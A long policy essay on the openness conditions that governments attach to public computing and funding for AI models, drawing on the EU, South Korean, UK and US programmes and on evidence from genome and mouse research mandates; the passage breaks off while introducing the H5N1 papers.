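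The proposed copyleft licence is a copyright licence, so it works only if developers need permission to train. If training on the code is fair use, they can ignore the licence. Calling a model a derivative work in a licence also doesn't make it one in law. DigiconAsia's *Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models* (2026) noted in June that the researchers had issued no final licence text and that courts had not yet settled whether models can be derivative works of their training data.

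Shanklin and colleagues asked whether current copyright law could support the idea, whether the case for copyleft in ordinary software carries over to AI, and how the benefits and risks compare across the two settings. Among the benefits they count more control for programmers, a stronger incentive to build open-source AI and less openwashing. The main risk is that people can misuse an open model directly. In the journal version, *The case for contextual copyleft* (2026), they call complementary regulation "essential to achieve a fair risk-benefit balance". They therefore concede that the licence isn't safe enough by itself, and endorse it only within a robust regulatory environment.

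Shanklin and colleagues' answer is only partly adequate, and how adequate it is depends on what the regulation does. They want the regulation to focus on responsible AI use. Rules about use can deter a company, but they do little about someone running a private copy unseen. The licence would also apply to the code in every country, including those with no such rules.

Regulating release would work better. If a law forbade publishing a dangerous model's weights, a developer under ordinary copyleft would have to keep the model to itself. It could still offer structured access unless the final text followed the Affero rule for online services.

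The law would not ban the release of many dangerous models, and in those cases the licence looks worse than a state contract. Under a state contract, a laboratory that found its model helped people break into computer systems could ask the funding agency to waive publication. Under the licence, it would need the consent of every programmer whose code it had used, possibly thousands of people. The licence could include a safety exception, but nobody would have the job of judging claims under it.

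Developers who dislike the terms would probably avoid them by leaving the code out or having an AI system rewrite it first. Hatta argues that copyleft has always relied on rewriting being more expensive than complying, and that AI is removing this barrier. The licence would then mostly bind people who meant to publish anyway, so it would add little openness and little danger. To open the strongest closed models, the licence would have to be hard to avoid, and its lack of a workable safety exception would then matter a great deal.

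### Asking for money, or controlling access

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes that developers give a share of their revenue, rather than open models, in return for training data. A national public trust would collect data from the internet and feedback from paid annotators, and license both to commercial developers. The money would support people who contribute to the commons, for example through a fund for artists, much as Canada's levy on cassettes and CDs pays its musicians. The trust could also require audits and structured access, such as limits on how fast anyone can send requests to a model. Chan and colleagues see collective decisions about how people use AI as part of democratising it, and they think unrestricted access could make those decisions harder to enforce.

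Publishing a model's weights can reduce what the trust earns from a revenue share. Suppose the trust takes 5% and the laboratory earns $20 million a year from its model, so the trust gets $1 million. If the laboratory publishes the weights, rival companies can host the same model without signing anything. If the laboratory's revenue then falls to $4 million, the trust gets $200,000. But if the model never makes money, the trust gets nothing from a revenue share, while published weights would still be useful to somebody.

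The trust also faces the legal problem that defeats share-alike, because a developer who can lawfully collect web pages for free has little reason to pay for them. To address this, Chan and colleagues suggest regulation and other incentives to bring developers in, and checks that those who join use only the trust's data. They also worry that developers will come to rely on text generated by other models, which would further weaken the trust's position.

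A public body has much more power over data that it alone holds, such as hospital records or an unpublished archive. It can refuse access to anyone who won't sign a contract, so it doesn't need to show that the model is an adaptation or that training infringes copyright. The contract can require the developer to publish the model, pay for the data or keep the weights private, and some genomic databases already restrict the sharing of models trained on their data. But a European research organisation might argue that some terms conflict with its right to mine data under Article 3. The body also loses this power if it puts the data on the open web, as open-data policies encourage many agencies to do.

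## Which programmes already ask for openness, and on what terms?

Governments that give away scarce computing time can set the terms, and the European Union, South Korea and the United States all ask for some kind of openness in return. They differ a good deal on how much developers must give back and on who judges whether they have complied. Few of these governments seem to have planned for developers who would rather not release a finished model.

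### Two million hours for a model or a paper

In November 2023 the European Commission opened the Large AI Grand Challenge, a contest for small and medium-sized companies. Each winner would receive €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI or Leonardo, supercomputers in Finland and Italy, according to MDIA's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, a notice from Malta's digital innovation authority. A thousand GPUs would take about twelve weeks to use that up. The company had to train a language model from scratch, for civil uses only, with at least 30 billion parameters. (A model's parameter count is roughly its number of weights.)

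When the winners' twelve months ended, LUMI's operators expected them either to release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings.

"Open-source licence for non-commercial use" is close to a contradiction, because open source, as the Open Source Initiative defines it, lets people use a work for any purpose, including commercial ones. Under a non-commercial licence, a university could study a winner's translation model, but a start-up that wanted to build a paid service on it would have to negotiate with the winner. This protects the winner's income, but people whose taxes bought the computing time may have to pay again for products that use the model.

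The option to publish findings matters more for safety. A company that disliked its own test results could publish a paper and withhold the weights, without asking permission or giving a reason. The Commission probably offered this option to attract commercial companies, in which case the safety benefit was unintended. The option also means that a company could use 2 million hours of public computing time and release only a paper.

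The contest drew 94 proposals, so these terms didn't deter small companies. The four winners were Lingua Custodia (language tools for finance), Unbabel (translation), Tilde (Baltic and Slavic languages) and Textgain (analysis of hate speech). EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, then gave the runner-up, Multiverse Computing, another 800,000 computing hours in Barcelona on the same terms, according to *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* from CORDIS, the Commission's research news service. Neither LUMI's operators nor CORDIS named anyone who would check the results, or any penalty for a winner that delivered less than promised.

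The results were mixed. Tilde published the weights of TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters, in 2025. Lingua Custodia, now Dragon LLM, produced a new model architecture and built the first model on it with 3.6 billion parameters, about an eighth of the contest's minimum. In *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*, the European Commission praised it for matching leading models with a third of the computing power and said larger versions were coming. The announcement doesn't mention a licence or where to download the weights. The small model isn't what the call asked for, but it isn't necessarily a poor result. If the architecture is as efficient as the Commission thinks, a good paper about it might be more useful to other developers than another middling 30-billion-parameter model.

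### What does EUROPA owe?

The Commission asked for more in February 2026, when it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. It offered a single prize of up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). EuroHPC had bought twelve supercomputers by then (EuroHPC JU, 2026). If those machines held, for illustration, 50,000 suitable GPUs in total, 2.5% would be 1,250 GPUs, or about 11 million GPU-hours over the year. That would be more than all five companies in the earlier contest received together.

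The winner must train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. The Commission wanted a modular design such as a mixture of experts, which splits a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Only companies owned and run by Europeans could lead a bid, and they needed a record of building models with more than 100 billion parameters, which few European companies can have had.

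It is harder to pin down what the winner owes in return. The organisers and their partners described it in several ways, which don't mean the same thing:

- According to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), from the Italian centre that hosts Leonardo, the model must follow open-science principles, including "open weights and architecture".
- The Commission's call expected open models that public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe could use widely.
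- In the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, a trade association told its members that bidders must commit to open science and "broad community access".
- When it named the winner in June, the Commission promised an open-source model.

If the winner put its model on a website and gave everyone in Europe a free account, that would arguably count as broad community access. It would also be structured access, since nobody would get the weights, and it would break the condition as CINECA described it. If the winner instead published the weights and kept its training code and data private, it would meet CINECA's version of the condition, but the model would be open-weight and not open-source in the strict sense. Anyone outside the consortium would need to work out which version it agreed to before they could hold it to its promise.

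On 19 June, the European Commission announced that the winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium includes two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research society and plans to release a model in 2027 with about 500 billion parameters, covering all 24 official EU languages, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, 2026).

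Domyn is a revealing choice because its usual business is selling what it calls "proprietary, fully governable solutions" to banks, governments and heavy industry. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists earlier Domyn models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, so the company was already working near the required scale. In Domyn (2026), the company's own announcement, its chief executive, Uljan Sharka, gave a plausible reason for giving away its largest model: the expertise, infrastructure and scientific capability needed to build a model matter more than the model itself. Domyn keeps all three when it publishes the weights. Its engineers will have trained a very large model at public expense, and their next one can be closed. Sharka also told reporters that one of Europe's two main problems is persuading European companies to adopt European systems, and a free model should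 help with that.

This partly answers the worry that openness conditions drive away the strongest applicants. The conditions drive away companies whose value lies in one particular model, but a company that mainly wants practice, reputation and customers may give up little by accepting them.

On safety, the Commission requires compliance with the EU's AI Act, which puts duties on the makers of the most capable models. None of the announcements from the Commission, CINECA or EuroHPC JU mentions a right to withhold the weights if tests go badly, or names someone who could grant one. If the consortium found in early 2027 that its model gave real help with breaking into computer systems, it would have to raise the problem with a Commission that has publicly promised an open model. The Commission might well agree to a delay, but the process would be easier for everyone if the terms already provided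 for one.

Other European projects promise more openness for smaller models. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* commits a group of research centres to publish data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics. Its models include one with 9 billion parameters and another with 32 billion. Another team, which trained a multilingual model on Leonardo, asked EuroHPC JU for time on the Barcelona machine because its first allocation was running out, and said it would release the result as open weights. In both cases the developers seem to want openness for its own sake, so requiring it changes little except that they can't later decide against it.

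### South Korea's tournament

South Korea uses openness both to choose developers and to decide how much to pay them. In June 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT invited bids for the Independent AI Foundation Model project, which aims to produce domestic models at least 95% as good as the leading models of the previous six months. The ministry planned to support up to five teams and to reduce that number through evaluations every six months.

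According to Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*, each team would start with 500 GPUs and could work up to more than 1,000. The state would help to buy and process data, and would match what a team spent on recruiting researchers from abroad, up to 2 billion won a year. The share of a project's cost that the state covered would depend on the company's size and on how open its model was. As an invented example, if a project cost 20 billion won and the state covered 50% for a closed model and 70% for an open one, the company would save 4 billion won by making its model open.

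Fifteen teams applied, and ten passed a first document review. In August 2025 the ministry chose Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. According to Asia Business Daily, the ministry said it had given high marks to the teams' plans to let other companies use their models commercially. Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research received either 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 1,024 H100s. Running 1,024 H100s for six months is about 4.5 million GPU-hours.

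LG AI Research, Upstage and SK Telecom were the three teams left by early 2026. In February the ministry added a fourth, led by the start-up Motif Technologies, which had lost in the first selection. Motif promised the most complete release of any team, covering "weights, code, and optimization libraries" under a licence allowing commercial use, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call* (Dokpamo is the project's Korean nickname). The state gave Motif 768 Nvidia B200 GPUs.

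In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif. At the team's request it published every score, which 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, set out in full:

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
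| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif came last despite having the best benchmark results and the broadest promise of openness. Openness had no separate mark, and although the experts may have considered it within their 35 points, a team couldn't count on that. Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG AI Research, so a separate mark could have changed the result if Motif had beaten LG by four points on openness.

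I think the weakness of scoring openness at entry is that it rewards a promise once, when a team has nothing yet to publish. After that, teams compete on performance, so by the second year they have every reason to put their effort into benchmarks and users. The ministry's original plan would have helped offset this by judging teams partly on how many derivative models other people had made from theirs. That rewards openness people use, but it also rewards early release, because nobody can build on a model before its weights are out. A team that spent three months of a six-month cycle on safety tests would have fewer derivatives to show.

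The same plan included safety checks among the benchmarks. A team that failed them would presumably lose points and perhaps its GPUs. None of the published terms covers what a team should do with a strong model that does badly on the safety checks, but a Korean team has some freedom here because the ministry never specified how it must release its model.

The ministry will pick two final teams early in 2027 (박, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*). Until then, it plans to give the three remaining teams more B200 GPUs (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*).

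### Three licences from one programme

Because the ministry left its teams this freedom, their licences differ. *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?* (Kim, 2026) compared them in July. People can download all three models, run them on their own machines, change them and use them commercially, but the licences set different terms for passing on a changed version.

SK Telecom released A.X K1 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, so anyone can sell an altered copy if they keep the required notices. Upstage also allows this for Solar Open 2, but the altered model's name must begin with "Solar" and its makers must credit the original. LG AI Research requires a separate agreement before anyone commercially distributes K-EXAONE or a model derived from it. A small company that adapts any of the three to read hospital notes can run the adapted model behind its own application.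 If the hospital wants a copy on its own computers because the notes mustn't leave the building, the company can supply an adapted A.X K1 or Solar Open 2 without further permission, but it needs LG's agreement to supply an adapted K-EXAONE.

Larger subsidies didn't bring more open terms either. SK Telecom chose the most permissive licence, though it got no state GPUs in the first round because it was leasing GPUs to the project. LG AI Research got state GPUs and kept the most control. SK Telecom did receive help with data, and the companies surely had commercial reasons for their choices. Still, if companies were offering openness in return for state support, one would expect the opposite pattern.

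Kim thinks LG's interest in keeping distribution rights is legitimate, because training is expensive and a larger company could otherwise earn more from the model than the people who built it. Kim also points out that although the project produces open weights for others to build on, the ministry makes its own teams design and train their models in Korea and doesn't let them start from foreign weights. This makes sense if the aim is to have Korean engineers who can train a model from scratch, but much less sense if it is to get the best open model for the money.

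In Korea, companies seem to mind losing control of the business much more than publishing a model. Korea first designed its national AI computing centre as a company in which public institutions would hold 51%, and two rounds of bidding drew no viable bids. After it cut the public share to under 30%, one consortium, led by Samsung SDS, came forward. Fifteen teams applied to the model project despite its openness terms.

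### Britain: open developers and open tests

The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced funding in June 2026 to give open-source AI developers access to computing, as Saran (2026) reported in *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*. Openness here is a condition of who may apply. An official can check a developer's past releases in an afternoon, whereas a promise about a future model takes a year or more to test. But unless the offer also includes a duty to publish, a developer that has released five open models could train its sixth on public machines and keep it private.

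Britain sets a more exact condition for data. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, a funding competition from the government's innovation agency, pays groups to build datasets for testing AI models and training new ones. Each project must deliver an openly accessible benchmark dataset, a description of the tasks and testing method, the software that runs the tests, and documentation. It must also deliver a full dataset, larger than the open benchmark, and state its licence and how people can get it.

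The agency requires openness for the tests and lets the applicant propose terms for the rest. A hospital group could publish a few thousand carefully anonymised scans as a benchmark and let researchers apply for the remainder. Test questions are fairly safe to publish in most fields, but biology is an exception, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains some of the answers. The main drawback of publishing tests is that they lose their value once developers have trained on the questions.

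### Two prices in the United States

The US Department of Energy runs some of the world's largest supercomputers in its national laboratories and lets outside researchers use them. Researchers who intend to publish their results in the open literature pay nothing for their approved time. A company can keep its results to itself if it pays the full cost. The same rule covers the department's particle beams and microscopes, and it is much older than the current wave of AI.

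Charging the full cost removes the subsidy, so taxpayers don't pay for results that are kept secret. But private work still takes machine time from other researchers, and the department has to limit how much time it sells for such work if it wants the facility to remain scientific.

"Results" here has its scientific meaning, so a laboratory could train a language model free of charge, describe the method and findings in a journal article, and never release the weights. The rule would disappoint anyone who hoped that public supercomputers would produce public models, but it creates very little of the danger that comes with irreversible release. At any time before publication, a user can also avoid the requirement by paying, without having to show that its results are dangerous. A university group that can't afford this is worse placed than a company and would have to negotiate.

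The National AI Research Resource pilot, which the US National Science Foundation started in January 2024, gives American researchers computing time, data and models from federal agencies and private companies. It supports open research, meaning research whose findings are expected to be public.

### Terms that governments haven't adopted yet

Kim proposes that South Korea ask more of AI companies the more public support they receive. A company that received only help with testing would owe little. One that trained its model on large numbers of state GPUs, with data the state had paid for and perhaps state investment as well, would have to give researchers access, the government lasting rights to use the model, and Korean companies a real opportunity to build on it. Kim rejects a rule that every supported model carry a permissive licence, because it would ignore what the developer had contributed.

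The government-use right is the most original part. A ministry that runs a public service on a supported model needs to know that it can keep running that version if the developer changes the licence, stops maintaining the model or sells itself to a foreign buyer. Kim suggests a permanent licence for defined government uses, with the essential code and documentation held in escrow by a neutral third party, which would hand them over if the developer failed. This would give the public security of supply without putting the weights on the open web.

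The state can also take its return as a shareholder. Korea's National Growth Fund, a five-year programme of investment and lending with a target of 150 trillion won, has approved a stake in Upstage, so the public may profit if the company does. The fund then has an interest in Upstage selling its model, which is in tension with a ministry scoring the company higher for giving the model away.

According to 안, the Korean ministry is discussing a new support scheme for top-tier models with other departments, and has said the scheme will go beyond existing methods. It hasn't announced whether the scheme will include openness. That decision will matter most for safety in this scheme, because its purpose is to produce a more capable model.

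Tan and colleagues also want governments to pay for the hardware that runs open models, and EUROPA will be a good test of whether people need that help. A 500-billion-parameter model should need a machine at least as large as the $200,000 one that Llama 3.1 405B needs, unless its makers compress it. Most of the small businesses and public offices that the Commission has in mind will rent such a machine or use a copy that a company hosts, so to them the model will look much like a closed service with more choice of provider.

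### The terms side by side

| Programme | What the recipient gets | What it owes | When | Who checks | Safety clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large AI Grand Challenge (EU, 2024) | €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours for each of four companies | Model under a non-commercial licence, or published findings | After 12 months | No checker announced | None announced, but a winner may publish findings and keep the model |
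| Frontier AI Grand Challenge (EU, 2026) | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year | Open weights and architecture | Release expected in 2027 | No checker announced for the release | Must comply with the AI Act; no announced right to withhold |
| Independent AI Foundation Model project (South Korea) | GPUs, data and money for researchers | A release on terms the team proposes; openness counted in selection and was to affect the state's share | During six-month rounds | The ministry, with outside experts and users | Safety checks planned in evaluations; no announced rule on withholding |
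| Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets (UK) | Project funding | Open benchmark and test software; stated access route for the full dataset | As part of the project | Innovate UK | None announced; applicants propose the access route for the full dataset |
| Department of Energy facilities (US) | Computing time, free or at full cost | Published results if the time is free | After the work | The facility, through its user agreement | No specific clause; a user can pay full cost and keep its results private |

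## What have openness mandates in science achieved?

Most AI programmes that ask for openness are too new for anyone to know what their terms achieve, but science funders have required researchers to share for three decades. Economists have been able to measure how free access affected later research in a few cases in genetics. Other researchers have checked whether scientists follow the sharing rules, with less encouraging results.

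### Daily release of the human genome

In the Human Genome Project, laboratories in six countries used public and charitable funding to work out the order of the bases, or chemical letters, in human DNA. The project's scientists and funders met in Bermuda in February 1996 and agreed that the large sequencing centres should put all their human sequences into the public domain as soon as possible. Under these Bermuda Principles, set out in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, centres would send finished sequences to public databases immediately, and some would release partial ones automatically every day. American policy had previously allowed centres six months.

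The scientists and funders at the meeting wanted to encourage research and to stop the centres from gaining a privileged position in exploiting what they had sequenced for the public good. Supporters of openness conditions now have the same worry about enclosure in AI.

*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces daily data release to biologists studying the worm *C. elegans*, who shared unfinished data to check its quality and coordinate their work. Two of them then argued for the same practice in the Human Genome Project. An AI laboratory that publishes only its model weights benefits less from sharing than the worm biologists did, because outsiders can't correct the weights.

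The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, also had a great deal of power because together they paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Other countries had to accept daily release to stay in the project, and Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to their own policies on publicly funded data. A centre that held back its sequences could expect this to count against it when it next applied for a grant.

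At another meeting in 1997, participants agreed on what a centre had to deliver, including no more than one error in 10,000 bases for most of the sequence. They also endorsed a trial in which centres would swap raw data and look for each other's mistakes. The European Commission has announced no requirements this exact for the winners of its AI contests.

Still, Maxson Jones and colleagues describe the Bermuda Principles as "aspirational and flexible in implementation and justification". Over the following years the project's leaders had to clarify how outsiders could use the data while still letting the sequencers publish the first journal article about it. Scientists get credit mainly through articles, and the rule might not have lasted if it had ignored their need to publish.

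### What a year of restriction cost

Economists could compare the public project with a private one run by Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter. Celera set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome within three years. It published a draft in February 2001 and stopped, while the public project carried on and by 2003 had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Until then, Celera controlled the genes that only it had sequenced. Anyone could view the data for free, and academics could use them for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute them and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory.

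Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, a working paper she revised in 2013, compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 genes that the public project released in 2001, the year of Celera's draft:

| By 2009 | Celera genes | Public genes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
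| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison is unfair to Celera, because the public project had targeted medically important genes early and left Celera with less promising ones. When Williams controlled for how many papers scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap in later papers shrank from about 0.9 per gene to about 0.3.

She therefore also followed individual genes over time. The number of papers about a gene rose in the first year after the gene entered the public domain and stayed higher. She then compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it sequenced in 2003. Earlier scientific interest didn't predict which year a gene would fall into, so the timing was close to random. Scientists were soon publishing at the same rate on both groups, but in 2008 they still knew less about the genes that had been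 restricted for the extra year. The results fit a simple model in which one more year of restriction permanently loses a year of research. Across all her tests, Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

Research suffered even though academics could use the data for free. Williams suggests that the terms put them off. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Commercial researchers had a different problem. To get a licence, they had to describe their idea to Celera, which was developing products of its own. An AI laboratory that releases a model "for research only" could likewise deter some of the researchers it means to allow if its licence is hard to understand.

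Williams cautions that scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, in which case the total loss was smaller than 20 to 30%. She also doesn't claim that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project moved its deadline up from 2005 to 2003 after Celera appeared, and many observers thought the competition was the reason. So the genome race supports putting openness conditions on public money, but not forcing them on companies that spend their own.

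### Why patents may have done less damage

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes, by contrast, had on average no quantitatively important effect on later innovation. They matched the sequences claimed in successful and unsuccessful patent applications to later research and commercial investment. A simple comparison would again mislead, because patented genes had looked more valuable than others before anyone patented them. Sampat and Williams corrected for this in two ways, one of which relied on the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others.

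The findings are compatible if the damage came from how Celera controlled access and not from ownership itself. An inventor has to disclose an invention to patent it, so anyone could read a patented sequence without signing a contract. Scientists could start work and deal with the patent later, or not at all. Celera's users had to accept its terms before they saw its sequences. This is only a plausible reading, because Celera's control and the patents also differed in how long they lasted and which genes they covered.

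If it is right, a state that wants people to build on a publicly supported model should care more about whether researchers can get the model without negotiating than about whether the developer keeps some commercial rights. LG AI Research's restriction on selling adapted copies of K-EXAONE would then do little harm to science, although it would still be a nuisance to Korean start-ups.

### Opening up the mice

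Geneticists study disease in genetically altered mice. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of making them. Onco mice carry added genes that make them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let a scientist switch off a gene in just one tissue. DuPont wanted annual reports on experiments, limits on passing mice to colleagues, and a share of the revenue from any resulting product. Many academics were furious, and some shared mice informally against their universities' advice.

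The NIH negotiated an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in 1998 and another on Onco mice in 1999. The agreements let academic scientists get the mice with a simple licence and no royalties from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit that breeds research mice. Nothing changed for knock-out mice, which scientists make by deleting genes, because the University of Utah held the patent on them and had never enforced it.

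*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used the difference to measure the effect of access. Scientists who use a type of mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it. The study counted these citations for 2,171 mice and compared the trend for DuPont's two types with the trend for the others. After a two-year settling-in period, citations to the newly accessible mice were 30% higher than they would otherwise have been. The effect grew from 22% in the first three years to 43% later.

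Most of the extra work came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a particular mouse before rose by 38%, while those by previous users rose by 13%, an increase that could have been chance. The work also became more varied. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains that papers about a given mouse usually cover less new ground as the years pass, judging by their keywords. After 1999 this pattern reversed for the DuPont mice, and papers about them began to use keywords that had not been attached to those mice before.

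Economists usually worry that inventors will stop inventing if they can't charge for the results. In the final version of the mouse study, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is only partly reassuring, because academics, who work largely for reputation, made most of these mice, and DuPont had already invented its techniques. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a company would train its next model after having to give away the last one. The sample of affected mice was also small, at 28 Cre-lox and 102 Onco mice.

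The NIH agreement on Cre-lox mice covered only non-commercial biomedical research, and DuPont kept the value of commercial applications. Scientists got the mice from a known supplier under a one-page agreement. The equivalent in AI would be a repository that sends a model's weights to any university researcher who signs a short form. This would probably capture much of the benefit that Murray and colleagues measured, without putting the weights on the open web. But a file is much easier to copy than a mouse, and if hundreds of universities held the weights, one of them would eventually leak them.

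### Do scientists obey?

The genetics studies show what happens when people can actually get the material. Many funders and governments have rules that are meant to ensure this access but don't.

Open-access mandates, which require researchers to make their papers free to read, are the most common kind of openness mandate. Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto examined about 1.3 million papers covered by 12 funders' mandates. Two-thirds were free to read, according to The Publication Plan's *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?* (2018). The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory notes that compliance was rising, although Larivière and Sugimoto warned that their data were full of quirks.

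The average covers large differences between funders. About 90% of papers funded by the NIH and the Wellcome Trust were free to read, compared with 23% for Canada's research council for the social sciences and humanities. The NIH has required authors to put their papers in its online archive since 2008, and from 2013 it delayed the next instalment of a grant if they hadn't. The Wellcome Trust also withheld money. Enforcement doesn't explain the whole gap, because biomedical researchers also had a well-run archive and the Canadian rule was much newer.

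Clinical trials show that sponsors often break a strict openness rule when no one enforces it. An American law of 2007 requires sponsors to post the results of many trials on a public register within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. According to HealthDay News (2020), they found that 40.9% had reported within the year and 63.8% had reported at all. That leaves about 1,500 trials with no posted results, even though patients had volunteered for them and doctors might have used the findings.

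The journalist Julie Steenhuysen reported that the regulations allow fines of $10,000 a day for late reporting, so a sponsor one year late could in theory owe $3.65 million. Yet the share of trials meeting the deadline hadn't improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues think this is probably because regulators weren't enforcing the law. According to InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*, their team had earlier found a similar failure on the European register, where reporting is also a legal duty.

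Looser promises to share data do even worse. Many journals ask researchers to state whether others can have their data, and a common answer is that the data are available on reasonable request. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) wrote to researchers who had said in 1,792 biomedical papers that they were willing to share their data. The three received data for only 122 of the papers, or 6.8%, and most of the researchers never replied. Some may have had good reasons to refuse, such as patient privacy, but then they shouldn't have made the offer. This result is a reason to be sceptical when an AI developer promises its training data "on request" in return for public computing time.

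### What funders ask for in 2026

Funders have responded by tightening their rules. The NIH used to let its grantees keep a paper behind a journal's paywall for up to a year. For papers accepted since 1 July 2025, it requires the accepted manuscript to be free in its archive on the day of publication. Since 2023 it has also required most applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data, and can hold them to it.

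Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires immediate open access to the papers it funds. It also expects open research data by default, with exceptions for reasons such as privacy and security. The Commission can reduce the grant of anyone who breaks the rules. A group of mostly European funders announced similar terms for papers in 2018 under the name Plan S.

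A university group that trained a model with a grant from either funder would have to make its paper free to read, but the open-access rules for papers wouldn't require it to release the model's weights.

### How much of this carries over to AI?

The mouse study is the best evidence for supporters who want to spread power over AI, since cheap access brought in people from outside the established circle. Starting work with a mouse from the Jackson Laboratory was cheap and downloading a gene sequence was free, but running a large language model takes expensive hardware. Newcomers may therefore gain less from a model's weights than from free accounts on public machines, where the state could also let them fine-tune the model.

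AI models also have closer substitutes than genes do. A scientist who needed one of Celera's genes could make a deal with Celera, sequence the gene again or wait. Researchers who can't get one laboratory's language model can usually download another that is nearly as good. So when one laboratory withholds its weights, science probably loses less than the 20 to 30% that Williams found for restricted genes. The loss may be as large or larger for a model with no real substitute, such as one that a hospital group trained on records nobody else can see.

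Delay also matters more for AI, because a human gene sequence will be as useful in ten years as it is today, whereas a language model may be out of date within a year or two. If the laboratory with the million GPU-hours holds its weights back for twelve months of safety testing, it could use up most of the period in which anybody would want them. People who propose a delay as an easy compromise between openness and caution should account for this loss, though it shrinks whenever a better open model comes out in the meantime.

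The economists who studied openness in research on genes and mice did not have to weigh harms against benefits, as anyone deciding whether to release a capable AI model must. Even a perfect study of the Bermuda Principles could therefore only help a state estimate how large the benefit of compulsory release might be, and the state would need other evidence to estimate the harm.

The evidence on enforcement applies much better to AI. A computing programme looks more like the Human Genome Project than like clinical trials, because it has one or two funders and a few recipients who will want more GPU-hours next year. The funder can refuse the next allocation, which is roughly what worked for the NIH. It can also see at once whether a laboratory has published its weights. Checking whether the laboratory has honestly described its training data takes experts and time, as the Linksys developers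 found when they tried to rebuild the router's software. States may therefore insist on weights because they are easy to check, and be lax about documentation, which is usually safer to publish and more useful to anyone testing the developer's claims.

Strict enforcement also removes a protection that loose enforcement provides by accident. If a state enforces its condition as loosely as regulators enforced trial reporting, a laboratory with a dangerous model can miss the deadline, probably without penalty. If the state copies the NIH and stops the next allocation, the laboratory loses computing time for being careful, unless its contract has a safety exception.

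## How do science funders treat results too dangerous to share?

The NIH makes its grantees' papers free to read, but researchers must apply to use its large collection of human genetic data. That restriction has lasted for nearly two decades. In 2011, the NIH also helped persuade two groups of scientists to consider leaving parts of the work it had funded out of their papers, but the attempt to edit the papers failed within months.

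### The bird flu papers

Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, each ran an NIH-funded study of H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Both groups produced forms that could spread between mammals, hoping to help health officials prepare in case the virus gained that ability in nature. In 2011 Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

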